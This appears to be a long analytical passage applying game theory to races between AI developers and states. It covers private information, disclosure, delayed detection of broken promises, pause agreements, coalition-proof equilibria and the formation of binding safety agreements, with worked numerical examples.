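In Fudenberg and Koh's main model, each firm sees the other's capability immediately. A real company may not know how capable a rival's unreleased systems are, and it may learn of a broken promise only months later. Not knowing a rival's capability changes how much safety a developer chooses, even in a game played once. Learning of a breach late makes a promise of restraint harder to sustain, even between developers that know they started with equal capability.

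### Best responses to an unknown rival

Bayesian Nash equilibrium is the solution concept for teams that know only their own capability, but it applies to any kind of private information. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) credits the theory of Bayesian games to Harsanyi's work of 1967. In such a game, each player has a type, which is what it privately knows about itself, such as its capability or costs. All players agree on how likely each type is. A strategy is a rule that assigns a choice to every type the player might be. Strategies form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium if each type's choice maximizes its expected payoff over the types its rivals might be, given its rivals' strategies.

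The three-developer example with the bonus for unanimous care shows what private information can do. Until now, everyone knew that care cost each developer 3, and all-careful was an equilibrium. Suppose instead that each developer knows only its own cost, and that costs are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 1 and 5, so the average is still 3. Care brings a developer 2, plus another 2 if both rivals are careful. If each rival is careful with probability *q*, a developer with cost *c* should be careful when

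*c* ≤ 2 + 2*q*².

Each developer is therefore careful only if its cost is below a cutoff, and *q* is the probability that a rival's cost falls below the same cutoff. The only solution is a cutoff of about 2.17 and a *q* of 29 per cent, so all three are careful in only 2.5 per cent of cases. A developer with a cost of 3 is now fast, because it doubts that both rivals have low costs and knows that they have the same doubt about it. If all costs were public, all-careful would be an equilibrium whenever no cost exceeded 4, which happens in 42 per cent of cases.

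### When disclosure raises or lowers the risk

Disclosing capabilities is less clearly helpful than disclosing costs. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study two states competing to build a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a state's performance is its capability minus its safety level, and only the winner's safety level affects the risk of disaster.

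The new element is luck. A state whose performance is higher by *d* wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−*md*)),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. A lead of 0.3 wins 65 per cent of the time at *m* = 2 and 95 per cent of the time at *m* = 10.

Suppose the two states are equally capable and know it, and each finds losing as bad as a disaster. If both choose safety level *s*, a small cut of ε raises a state's chance of winning by *m*ε/4, which is worth *m*ε*s*/4. The cut also makes disaster more likely by ε in the half of cases that the state would have won anyway, a loss of ε/2. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = 2/*m*, so the states choose complete safety if *m* is 2 or less, a safety level of 0.5 if *m* is 4, and 0.2 if *m* is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that more decisive races are more dangerous for most values of the other inputs.

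They solve the model for three cases, where the states know neither state's capability, only their own, or both. In the first case, if the ceiling µ on capability is 1 and losing is as bad as a disaster, their formula gives a disaster risk of 50 per cent in a perfectly decisive race, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The risk drops to 25 per cent at *m* = 4 and to zero at *m* = 2.

When private capabilities become public, states that discover a wide gap compete less, but states that discover a narrow gap cut safety sharply to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is less risky than private information unless the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues had found that information tends to raise the risk, but they assumed that the best performer always wins, so even a tiny advantage settles a close race. When luck also affects who wins, a small cut in safety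 improves a state's chance of winning only slightly, so states have less reason to make it.

In an invented example, disclosure can lower or raise the risk. Each of two developers is equally likely to be weak or strong, a strong developer has 0.6 more capability than a weak one, and losing is again as bad as a disaster.

| Decisiveness *m* | Disaster risk if each knows only its own capability | Disaster risk if both capabilities are public |
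|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| 4 | 38% | 43% |

When developers learn each other's strength, the average risk falls at *m* = 2 but rises at *m* = 4. At *m* = 2, a weak developer that doesn't know its rival's strength chooses a safety level of 0.86. If it learns that its rival is weak too, both choose complete safety. If it learns that its rival is strong, it lowers its safety to 0.75. At *m* = 4, two strong developers that learn they are evenly matched lower their safety from 0.73 to 0.5, while two weak ones raise theirs only from 0.43 to 0.5. The average risk for evenly matched pairs therefore rises from 42 to 50 per cent, and the risk for unequal pairs rises from 34 to 35 per cent. At *m* = 1.5, only a weak developer that knows its rival is strong cuts its safety.

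Disclosure reduces the risk in only one of the three rows, and only slightly. The example supports the view that luck can reverse the effect of disclosure, but disclosure may help only within a narrow range, and that range depends on how capabilities are distributed.

In a preliminary draft of the same work, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Emery, Park and Trager suggest that a lead in the AI race would be more decisive if developers could reach transformative AI by adding computing power to known methods. It would be less decisive if they still had to search among many uncertain approaches. The published article also considers races in which the loser's technology, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. These races become more dangerous as the loser's safety matters more relative to the winner's, because each state relies partly on the other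 to prevent disaster.

These comparisons treat disclosure as all or nothing, but partial disclosure can work better than either extreme. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* describes a contest between an attacker and a defender in which an AI system that both trust knows the true situation. The defender's expected payoff is 1/2 if the system reveals nothing or everything, and 3/4 if it reveals part of what it knows.

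### A breach that rivals notice late

The repeated three-developer example has no uncertainty about capability, and so far everyone has seen each round's choices as soon as the round ended. Suppose instead that the others notice a breach only after *k* rounds. Under the grim trigger, a developer that cheats now gets 4 in each of *k* rounds before its payoff falls to 0. With a discount factor of δ, keeping the promise is at least as good when

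3/(1 − δ) ≥ 4(1 − δᵏ)/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to δᵏ ≥ 0.25. If rivals notice after one round, a δ of 0.25 is enough, as before. The requirement rises to 0.5 if they need two rounds and to 0.71 if they need four.

The punishment must therefore begin soon enough that a payoff at that date is still worth at least a quarter of the same payoff today. If a round lasts a month, developers can sustain caution with a delay of up to 13 months when δ is 0.9, or 27 months when δ is 0.95. A larger temptation shortens the maximum delay. If a lone fast developer got 20 a round instead of 4, the maximum at a δ of 0.95 would be only three months.

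The calculation assumes that developers cannot detect cheating from their own payoffs. In the example, however, each careful developer's payoff would drop from 3 to 1 in the first round of cheating, which would reveal the cheating. Late detection is more plausible when cheating instead raises the risk of disaster, which nobody can observe directly until a disaster happens.

### Models that stay inside the company

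A company can also hide its progress by using a new AI system internally before releasing it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh add a deployment lag *L* to their model of two firms and a moving safety threshold. A new system becomes visible to the rival, and starts to generate profit and risk, only after this lag. A firm that stops pacing and races can therefore build an extra lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival reacts, where *g* is the speed of safety progress. If the rival then races at the same speed, it never closes the gap.

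The effect of the lag depends on the effective hazard, the original model's measure of danger. The two cutoffs are the same as before, and α is again the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it.

- **Below (1 − *g*)(α − β):** No equilibrium sustains pacing, however short the lag.
- **Between this cutoff and (1 − *g*)α:** Pacing is an equilibrium if the lag is no longer than a critical value *L*\*. This result requires that the hazard always stays below the upper cutoff.
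- **At or above (1 − *g*)α:** Pacing is an equilibrium at any lag.

In the middle range, firms pace because they expect a race once a rival discovers a breach. The longer the lag, the more a firm can earn before that race begins. In the high range, firms pace even without that threat, because a firm that races while its rival paces adds (1 − *g*)α to its profit growth but loses at least as much to the effective hazard.

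The table applies their formula to the earlier worked case, with α = 2, β = 1, *g* = 1/2, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard. The last column shows how much more profit a firm would make with the lead built up during a lag of *L*\* than it would under pacing.

| Hazard | Critical lag *L*\* | Profit gain from the hidden lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Pacing impossible | – |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
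| 0.75 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1.0 or more | No limit | – |

The lags are in the model's own units of time, so they can't be converted into months. They still show that the same delay can end restraint at one level of danger but not at another. Joint racing is also an equilibrium at every lag. These results use Nash equilibrium, so they don't establish whether a firm that had taken the lead would want to keep racing.

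Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, for example through an outside evaluator working inside the company. Their model may understate the problem, because it assumes that an AI system brings no profit and no danger before deployment. A company that used such a system internally to speed up its own research would gain more from secrecy, and an accident during internal use would endanger everyone sooner.

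### When a rival's restraint goes unseen

Delays in learning that a rival has stopped can also prevent developers from ending a race that both want to end. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that can each stop development permanently. The danger comes from advancing the technology rather than using it, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees the other's decision immediately, one can stop when it knows its rival will follow. If the rival finds out later, the firm that stops first falls behind while the rival continues to create danger for both.

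Suppose a firm's own progress raises its profit by 30 per cent a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 10 per cent. Firms discount profits at 25 per cent a year, and the hazard of disaster is 35 per cent a year while either firm develops. A firm's expected discounted profit is then 4 times its current annual profit if both stop now, and 2.5 times if both race until disaster. If one firm stops first and its rival stops on noticing, the first firm gets 3.3 times its current annual profit when noticing takes six months on average, 2.5 times when it takes two years, and 2.3 times when it takes three. If the average delay is longer than two years, neither firm gains by stopping first, so racing until disaster is an equilibrium.

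When a firm doubts that its rival would ever stop, faster news about the rival can discourage the firm from stopping first, because it loses less by waiting for proof that the rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find that at intermediate levels of trust, greater transparency can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. That equilibrium returns only when detection is fast enough to remove the advantage of waiting.

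### Two states and a shrinking response window

Even a fixed detection delay can become more dangerous over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a 36-month pause agreed by two states, a leader and a follower six months behind. Both stop capability research but continue safety research. At the start of the agreement, a follower that secretly resumes capability research needs 12 months to catch the paused leader. The response window is this catch-up time minus any time the leader needs to restart its own programme.

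The window shrinks although the capability gap stays the same. The states' computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's calibration. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more computing power and reaches the leader's frozen position sooner. After 24 months of compliance, the follower would need only 5.74 months to reach it.

The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. A successful secret advance gives 3.2, and a state that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. Monitoring produces evidence of a secret advance at random, at an average rate of *f* findings a month. If the evidence arrives within a window of *w* months, the other state restarts and both get the racing payoff of 1. The cheat escapes detection in time with probability exp(−*fw*), so compliance is at least as good as cheating when

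2.5 ≥ 1 + 2.2 × exp(−*fw*).

This requires *fw* to be at least 0.383, which corresponds to a 32 per cent chance of timely detection. Monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27*f*, and neither state will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from cooperation. *f* can therefore be at most 0.056 findings a month, so cooperation is possible only if the response window is at least 6.89 months.

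| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Payoff from cooperation after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The last payoff is below the payoff of 1 that each state would get from racing, so neither would pay for enough monitoring. Cooperation can be sustained until month 18.9, or until month 31.8 if monitoring costs half as much. After that, the agreed restart would come before a state that cheated could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, cooperation is impossible from the start. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme moves the baseline date from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

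Closer rivals have less time to respond. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind the leader but with equal computing power would need 4.4 months to catch up. The two states could not sustain an agreement at the baseline cost, but they could begin one at half that cost. Developers in the same country may be even closer, though Gan's players are states and their payoffs include national control.

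The dates depend on assumptions. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. Gan assumed a rate of growth in computing power, a cost of monitoring and a fixed 12-month window for responding to a breach by the leader, and states that there is no evidence to guide the choice of values placed on survival and control. Gan also counts a breach as successful once the follower passes the paused leader. In the calibration, however, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months would still reach the final capability milestone first, so the follower's breach would not be decisive if only that milestone mattered.

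The probabilities of catastrophe in the game are also assumptions, and they are lower than those in the takeoff scenario. When Gan substitutes the scenario's figures, racing at the start of the pause carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather tolerate a breach than restart, so its threat to restart would not deter one. After 6.1 months, safety research has made racing safe enough for the threat to become credible. At the baseline monitoring cost, cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4.

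## Can developers escape a bad equilibrium by talking, without a contract?

All-fast is a Nash equilibrium of the three-developer example because no developer gains by becoming careful alone. If the developers can talk before they choose, they might agree to become careful together. *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I* (Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston, 1987) considers players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. An agreement among such players has to be self-enforcing, so it must at least be a Nash equilibrium. But a Nash equilibrium may still not be self-enforcing, because a group of players may all gain by deviating together.

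### Changes that a whole group prefers

Robert Aumann proposed a test for joint changes in 1959. Aumann (1960), in *Acceptable Points in Games of Perfect Information*, defines a strong equilibrium as a set of choices from which no coalition can raise the payoffs of all its members while the remaining players keep their choices. In symbols, the choices *a* form a strong Nash equilibrium if, for every coalition S and every alternative bₛ open to it, at least one member i has

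uᵢ(a) ≥ uᵢ(bₛ, a₋ₛ).

A coalition can have a single member, so every strong Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium.

The example has no strong Nash equilibrium. No developer gains by leaving all-fast alone, but any pair gains by becoming careful together, and all three gain even more if they all do, so all-fast is not strong. Every other outcome includes at least one careful developer, who would gain 1 by switching to fast.

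*Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2026) proves the same for the two-player prisoner's dilemma. It proposes measuring an outcome's instability by the largest average gain per member that any coalition could get by leaving it. In the three-developer example, this gain is 3 when all are fast and 1 when all are careful. Its lowest possible value is 0.75, when each developer is careful three quarters of the time. This measure always gives an answer, but it uses average gains, as if a coalition's members could share their payoffs. It also doesn't account for whether a joint change would last.

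### Changes that the group would keep to

A joint move from all-fast to all-careful would not last, because each developer would then gain by going back to fast. Moreno and Wooders (1996), in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, argue that strong equilibrium is too demanding because even such an unstable joint change can rule out an outcome. Coalition-proof equilibrium, which Bernheim and colleagues introduced, considers only joint changes that would survive further changes by members of the group.

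The definition starts with one player and builds up to larger groups. Ali and Liu (2019), in *Coalitions in Repeated Games*, restate it as follows:

- With one player, a choice is coalition-proof if it gives that player its highest payoff.
- With more players, an outcome is self-enforcing if the choices of every smaller group are coalition-proof in the game that the group would play if everyone else's choices were fixed.
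- A self-enforcing outcome is coalition-proof if no other self-enforcing outcome gives every player more.

In the three-developer example, each developer does best by being fast, whatever the other two choose. So if the third developer's choice is fixed, the only self-enforcing outcome for a pair is that both are fast. Likewise, all-fast is the only self-enforcing outcome for all three. All-careful would give everyone more, but because it isn't self-enforcing, all-fast is still coalition-proof.

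This result holds however large the benefit from care is, as long as being fast remains each developer's best choice. Moreno and Wooders prove that if repeatedly eliminating strictly dominated strategies leaves only one outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof.

*Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023) uses a simpler test, in which a joint change counts if no single member would then gain by changing again. It gives the same answer here. The two tests can give different answers when a group of three or more changes together, because Bernheim and colleagues also check whether a smaller group within it would break away.

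### When trust is the only obstacle

Talking can help more in the version of the example with a bonus for unanimous care, where each developer gets 5 if all three are careful. No outcome gives any developer more than 5, so no coalition can gain by leaving all-careful, which makes it both a strong and a coalition-proof equilibrium. All-fast is now neither, because all three developers can raise their payoffs from 0 to 5 by switching together, and none would want to switch back.

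The agreement has to include all three, because an agreement between only two would unravel as in the basic example.

Talk can therefore help when developers avoid caution only because they doubt that the others will be careful. It fails when each developer would gain by being fast even if it were sure the others would be careful. The race game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* can be either kind of game. The table shows its equilibria for two players who must each be always safe or always unsafe, and what they imply for talk.

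| Risk of a setback for a player who is always unsafe | Equilibria | What an agreement to be safe could do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 13% | Both unsafe | Nothing, because both prefer this to both being safe |
| 13% to 51.5% | Both unsafe | Nothing, because each would break the agreement |
| 51.5% to 92% | Both safe; both unsafe | Move both players from unsafe to safe |
| Above 92% | Both safe | Nothing, because each is safe anyway |

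The thresholds would change if players could respond to each other's earlier choices.

Some theoretical work supports the idea that talk solves problems of trust. *Communication, Renegotiation and Coordination with Private Values* (Heller and Kuzmics, 2020) studies coordination games in which players talk before they act and each privately knows how much it values the possible outcomes. In equilibria that further talk would not upset, the players always coordinate, and they choose the outcome they both prefer whenever there is one.

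In the example with the bonus, however, a developer has a reason to promise care even if it plans to be fast, because each careful rival adds 2 to its payoff whether it is careful or fast itself. Its promise is therefore weak evidence of what it will do. Coalition-proof equilibrium assumes that developers trust an agreement once they see that it is self-enforcing and better for everyone. If they still doubt each other, they may stay fast.

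### Recommendations from a third party

A mediator can sometimes help even if it can't enforce its advice. It randomly chooses a combination of actions, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each player only its own action. This is a correlated equilibrium if each player does best by following its recommendation when the others follow theirs.

In the earlier game of chicken between two countries, each gets 6 if both hold back and 2 if both accelerate. If only one accelerates, it gets 7 and the other gets 3. Suppose the mediator is equally likely to recommend that both hold back, that only the first accelerates, or that only the second does. A country advised to accelerate knows that its rival has been advised to hold back, so it expects 7 if it obeys and 6 if it doesn't. A country advised to hold back thinks its rival is equally likely to hold back or accelerate, so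 it expects 4.5 either way and has no reason to disobey.

Under the mediator's scheme, each country gets 5.33 on average, and they never both accelerate. If they instead chose independently, in the equilibrium where both behave alike, each would accelerate half the time and get 4.5 on average, and both would accelerate a quarter of the time. The mediator's advice must be private, because a country told to hold back would accelerate if it knew its rival had been told the same.

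Players can achieve some of this coordination by talking, without a mediator. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms deciding whether to enter a market that can support only one of them. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each enters with probability one half and loses 0.5 on average. They can do better if each first announces "Enter" with probability three quarters. If only one announces "Enter", that firm enters and the other stays out. Otherwise, each enters with probability one half. The average loss falls to 0.31, and the chance that both enter falls from 25 to 16 per cent.

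In the basic three-developer example, neither a mediator nor announcements can help. A developer advised to be careful gains 1 by being fast instead, whatever the others are advised to do, so the only correlated equilibrium is for all three to be fast. With the bonus, a mediator could recommend care to everyone, but the developers could agree on that without one.

### When someone can always make a better offer

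*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (2021) says that a strong equilibrium "almost never exists", and gives a three-player game that has none even if players can make their choices depend on one another's. *Strong Nash equilibria and mixed strategies* (2015) reports another criticism, that the concept allows unlimited private communication. A weaker version considers only coalitions up to a chosen size, which may suit developers that can negotiate in pairs but not all together. All-fast fails even this version in the three-developer example, because two developers can gain by switching together.

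Coalition-proof equilibria can also fail to exist when there are three or more players. Moreno and Wooders give a game in which any two of three players can secure a total of 5 and leave the third with nothing. Suppose players 1 and 2 act together and get 3 and 2. Player 3 can then offer player 2 a deal in which player 2 gets 3 and player 3 gets 2. Player 1, now left with nothing, can offer player 3 a payoff of 3 and take 2. Player 2 can then return to player 1 on the original terms. Neither member of a new pair would leave it unilaterally, so each deal is self-enforcing and upsets the one before it. Three developers choosing partners for an exclusive research alliance could face the same cycle.

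Each deal in the cycle counts as self-enforcing only because the definition does not let player 2 leave player 1 to join player 3. After a group deviates, only smaller groups within it may deviate further. Chakravorti and Kahn (1991), in *Universal Coalition-Proof Equilibrium*, discuss the game theorist Ehud Kalai's objection that members could also recruit outsiders. They explain that the restriction avoids an information problem. If agreements are private, an outsider doesn't know what the defectors had agreed to do, and so cannot tell whether it would gain by joining them.

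Chakravorti and Kahn's own concept lets defectors recruit an outsider that can infer from their interest in leaving that it would gain too. Neither this concept nor coalition-proofness implies the other. Allowing recruitment still does not make care stable in the basic three-developer example. Apart from borderline cases, every equilibrium under their definition is also a Nash equilibrium, and the only Nash equilibrium in the example is all-fast.

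### If the developers keep meeting

Repeating the game can make careful outcomes strong equilibria. Aumann considers players who repeat a game forever and care only about their average payoffs. He shows that the payoffs possible in a strong equilibrium are those for which the players outside any coalition can stop it from raising every member's payoff. The payoffs of 3 each when all three developers are careful meet this condition. If the developers outside a coalition are fast, a lone developer can get at most 0, and the members of a pair can get at most 1 each. All three together cannot each get more than 3.

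Ali and Liu point out that strong equilibrium in a repeated game lets deviating players commit to long-term plans that may not be credible. They require instead that no coalition could gain by changing its choices in any round, given how play would continue afterwards. The grim trigger fails both this test and Farrell and Maskin's, because all three developers would gain by dropping the punishment together, even for a single round.

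Ali and Liu find that sufficiently patient players can still cooperate if the plan singles out one member of any deviating group for later punishment. That member then refuses to join, so the group cannot form. They also find that secret payments can undo this, because the group could compensate that member for the punishment.

### What two-player models leave out

With two developers, the only coalition with more than one member is the pair. Moreno and Wooders show that an equilibrium is then coalition-proof exactly when no other equilibrium is better for both players. In the two-developer case, coalition-proofness therefore helps to choose between equilibria but does not address rival alliances or excluded players.

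Most formal models of the AI race have either two players or identical players. Fudenberg and Koh, Choi and colleagues, and RAND's Abraham and colleagues model two players, while Gan models three identical labs. *GT-HarmBench* uses two-player games with symmetric payoffs, partly to separate the choice of whether to cooperate from differences in power or information. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a two-company race to more companies, changing only the payoffs within each round.

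Whether talk works can depend on how the developers differ. Suppose in the three-developer example, the bonus of 2 depends only on care by two leading developers and goes only to them. If both leaders are careful while the third is fast, each leader gets 3 but would get only 2 by switching to fast. The third gets 4, the most it can get in any outcome, so it has no reason to join another agreement. This outcome is a strong Nash equilibrium, and the two leaders can reach it from all-fast without the third's agreement.

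## How many developers would join a binding safety agreement?

In the basic three-developer example, talk cannot make everyone careful, because each developer would gain 1 by breaking its word. Suppose instead that promises bind, so a developer that signs a safety agreement has to be careful. Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative Concurrent Games*, note that cooperative game theory assumes such promises without specifying what enforces them. Even when promises bind, a developer may do better by not signing.

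### What a group can get depends on the outsiders

A coalition structure is a division of all the players into groups, which can have a single member. Three developers can form five coalition structures: all separate, one of three possible pairs with the third developer outside, or all together. Suppose the groups act independently and each maximizes its members' total payoff. A developer on its own is still fast. In a pair, one member's care subtracts 3 from the total payoff and adds 4, so both members are careful. In a group of three, it subtracts 3 and adds 6, so all three are careful.

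| Coalition structure | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | 0 | 0 |
| Two sign | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| All three sign | 3 | – | 9 |

A developer on its own gets 0 if the other two are also separate and 4 if they have an agreement, so its payoff can't be given as a single number. A partition function gives every group a payoff for each coalition structure. Much of cooperative game theory uses the simpler characteristic function, which gives each coalition a fixed payoff however the outsiders organise themselves (Montero, 2023). To put the example in that form, an analyst has to assume how the others would react when a developer leaves.

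### What happens to those left behind?

The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition can improve on by breaking away. Whether it includes the outcome where every developer is careful and gets a payoff of 3 depends on how the remaining developers are assumed to react when a coalition leaves.

| Reaction of the other two when one developer leaves | Payoff to the leaver | Name of the core | Is all-careful in it? |
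|---|---|---|---|
| They do whatever hurts the leaver most | 0 | Alpha-core | Yes |
| They split up and each does what is best for itself | 0 | Gamma-core | Yes |
| They stay together and careful | 4 | Delta-core | No |

If two developers leave together, each gets 1 in every case, because the third developer is fast on its own. The full agreement is therefore threatened only when a developer would leave alone. If the other two would stay careful after one left, each developer must get at least 4 to remain. Keeping all three would take 12, but only 9 is available, so the delta-core is empty even if the developers can pay one another.

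The alpha-core and gamma-core, by contrast, contain many outcomes. With side payments, they include any division of the total of 9 that gives each developer at least 0 and each pair at least 2, even 7 for one developer and 1 for each of the others. Without side payments, they also include the outcome in which two developers are careful and the third is fast. The two careful developers would like the third to join, but the third already gets 4 and has no reason to.

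The alpha-core relies on threats that the remaining developers might not carry out. Ray and Vohra (1997), in *Equilibrium Binding Agreements*, see no reason for the remaining players to act in such a "bloodthirsty fashion". In the example, the two remaining developers would each get 1 by staying careful and 0 by racing to punish the leaver. The gamma-core doesn't assume that they want to punish, but it assumes that their agreement collapses even though both would want to keep it.

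Gutierrez and colleagues consider a version of the core in which a departure has to benefit the departing players only against credible responses, meaning those that leave the remaining players no worse off than before. This doesn't settle the example, because once one developer races, the other two get at most 2 each whatever they do, compared with 3 under the full agreement, so none of their responses is credible.

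An alliance can also harm the developer it excludes. Suppose any two of three developers can pool their capability research and gain 2 each, while the third loses 4. If all three pool their research, nobody gains an advantage and each gets 0. However the three divide their total of 0, some pair gets 0 or less between them and could get 4 by forming its own alliance, so the core is empty. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, finds the same kind of instability in a model of cooperation between agents that cannot communicate. When each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from all the players, the core can be empty if outsiders respond to a coalition with a Nash equilibrium. It is never empty if they respond in the worst way for the coalition, within limits that rule out deliberate threats.

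### Two sign and one stays out

Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed a test for whether a cartel is stable in 1983, and Scott Barrett applied it to environmental treaties in 1994. An agreement passes if no signatory gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, assuming everyone else's membership stays the same.

- **All three sign:** A developer that leaves gets 4 instead of 3, so this agreement fails.
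- **Two sign:** A signatory that leaves gets 0 instead of 1, because the agreement then has only one member, who goes back to being fast. The outsider would get 3 instead of 4 by joining. This agreement passes.
- **Nobody signs:** Two developers can go from 0 to 1 each by signing together.

Exactly two developers therefore sign. They each get a payoff of 1, and the outsider gets 4. All three do better than they would in a race, but their total payoff is only two thirds of what it would be under full cooperation. The agreement also creates a dispute over who signs, since every developer would rather be the outsider.

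Adding developers does not enlarge the agreement. With ten developers and the same payoffs, the test still predicts two signatories, because two is the smallest group that gains from being careful together and any larger group would lose a member. The two signatories get 1 each and the eight outsiders get 4 each, although each developer would get 17 if all ten were careful. If each careful developer instead added only 0.45 to everybody's payoff, a group would need seven members to gain from being careful, and seven would sign. But full cooperation would then be worth only 1.5 to each developer, so in this example an agreement attracts many signatories when there is little to gain from it.

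Heitzig (2026), in *Does the grand coalition form?*, similarly summarises the classical work on environmental treaties as finding that stable coalitions are small when only one coalition may form and members may leave freely. Heitzig also gives an example in which not even two players would sign an agreement. In it, three players contribute to a public good, and each contributes less when the others contribute more.

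| Number of signatories | Payoff to each signatory | Payoff to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.438 |
| 2 | 0.431 | 0.472 |
| 3 | 0.450 | – |

When two players sign and contribute more, the outsider cuts its contribution by a third, and the signatories end up slightly worse off than with no agreement. A full agreement would benefit everyone, but any member could do better by leaving. Under the cartel test, therefore, nobody signs. The three-developer example is more favourable to an agreement because an outsider there is fast whatever the others do, so it cannot respond to their care by taking more risk.

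In the version with the bonus for unanimous care, by contrast, all three developers sign. They hardly need a binding agreement, though, because all three being careful is already a Nash equilibrium.

### The first to commit

The cartel test predicts how many developers sign, but not which ones. *Sequential Formation of Coalitions in Games with Externalities and Fixed Payoff Division* (Bloch, 1996) models how groups form when players move in a fixed order. The first player proposes a group that includes itself, and the invited players accept or refuse in turn. If all accept, the group forms and the game continues among the remaining players. A player that refuses makes the next proposal. Once a group has formed, it can't break up or admit new members.

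In the example, the first developer can propose a group of only itself, which commits it to stay out. The other two then form a pair, because each gets 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. The first developer gets 4, more than the 3 it would get by proposing an agreement of all three. Moving first helps here because it lets a developer refuse before the others can. But if two developers could both declare that they would never sign, each would get 0.

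Bloch's process also allows several separate agreements, which can change the outcome when there are more developers. Suppose we add a fourth developer to the example. If the first mover stays out, the second does best by staying out too, so only the last two are careful and the first mover gets 4. If the first mover instead forms a pair with another developer, the remaining two do best by forming their own pair, so all four are careful and each gets 5. The table compares this process with the cartel test, which allows only one agreement.

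| Developers | Careful under the cartel test | Careful under Bloch's process |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 |

If the number of developers is odd, the first mover can stay out of the agreement, knowing all the others will be careful. If the number is even, its refusal would lead another developer to refuse too.

*Sequential Coalition Formation and the Core in the Presence of Externalities* (Kóczy, 2006) shows that, in a modified version of Bloch's game, the equilibria that do not depend on the order of play coincide with a version of the recursive core. In the recursive core, when a group breaks away, the remaining players are expected to settle on a stable arrangement among themselves.

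### Agreements that can only break up

Ray and Vohra instead start with all the players in one coalition. Any group may leave to form its own coalition, but its members cannot return or join another. Players can make binding agreements within their coalition but not with other coalitions. A group that considers leaving therefore has to predict whether it will itself break up, and whether the group it leaves behind will.

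In the three-developer example, suppose that all three have agreed to be careful and one then leaves the agreement. The remaining two would each see their payoff fall from 1 to 0 if they separated, so they stay together and the developer who left gets 4. The delta-core assumes that the remaining developers stay together, while Ray and Vohra's method derives this in the example from their incentives. Since any of the three could leave in this way, no agreement among all three survives.

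With four developers, the full agreement survives. If one left, the other three would get 3 each, and one of them could get 4 by leaving too. Only two would then remain careful, and the first to leave would get 4 instead of the 5 it had under the full agreement, so no developer leaves if it expects another to follow. With five developers, the full agreement fails because the four left behind would hold together for this same reason, and the first to leave would get 8 instead of 7.

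Ray and Vohra find similar cycles in two economic applications. In the first, firms selling the same product choose how much to produce. Ray and Vohra calculate the results for up to nine firms. With five to eight firms, every equilibrium leaves joint gains unused, but at least one captures them all with fewer firms or with nine. In the second application, players pay for a public good. When an agreement among all players fails, one group produces the good and the rest benefit without contributing, as the outsider does in the three-developer example.

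These results contradict a common view in economics, associated with Ronald Coase, that people who have full information and can write binding contracts will capture all the gains from cooperation. Ray and Vohra show that with three or more players, there are many games in which every binding agreement is inefficient. So being able to enforce a safety agreement does not ensure that every developer joins it.

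### Bringing the outsider in later

The result depends partly on the rule that groups cannot merge again. When two of the three developers have signed and the third stays out, their payoffs are 1, 1 and 4. Bringing the outsider in would raise the total from 6 to 9, and splitting the extra 3 equally would make all three better off, with payoffs of 2, 2 and 5. Hyndman and Ray's *Coalition formation with binding agreements* (2007) studies agreements that parties can change at any time, but only if every existing signatory consents. It reports a general efficiency result for three-player games with externalities, which holds because each player has enough veto power.

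Heitzig also lets members end agreements and lets a new agreement include earlier ones, as when two countries link their carbon markets and later join a global market. The signatories of each new agreement share the gain it brings over the situation just before they signed. In the three-developer example with equal shares, a full agreement signed at the outset gives 3 to each developer, while one signed after a pair has formed gives 2 to each member of the pair and 5 to the developer that held out. Holding out can therefore improve a developer's terms without preventing full cooperation.

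Heitzig proves that once the players reach a full agreement, they never leave it, however patient they are. A member that cancels the agreement returns everyone to the situation in which they signed it. If a developer expected to gain from cancelling and waiting for the other two to form a pair, it would have held out instead of signing. Cancelling an earlier agreement inside the larger one also gives its members no new option, because they could already have cancelled it before they signed the larger one.

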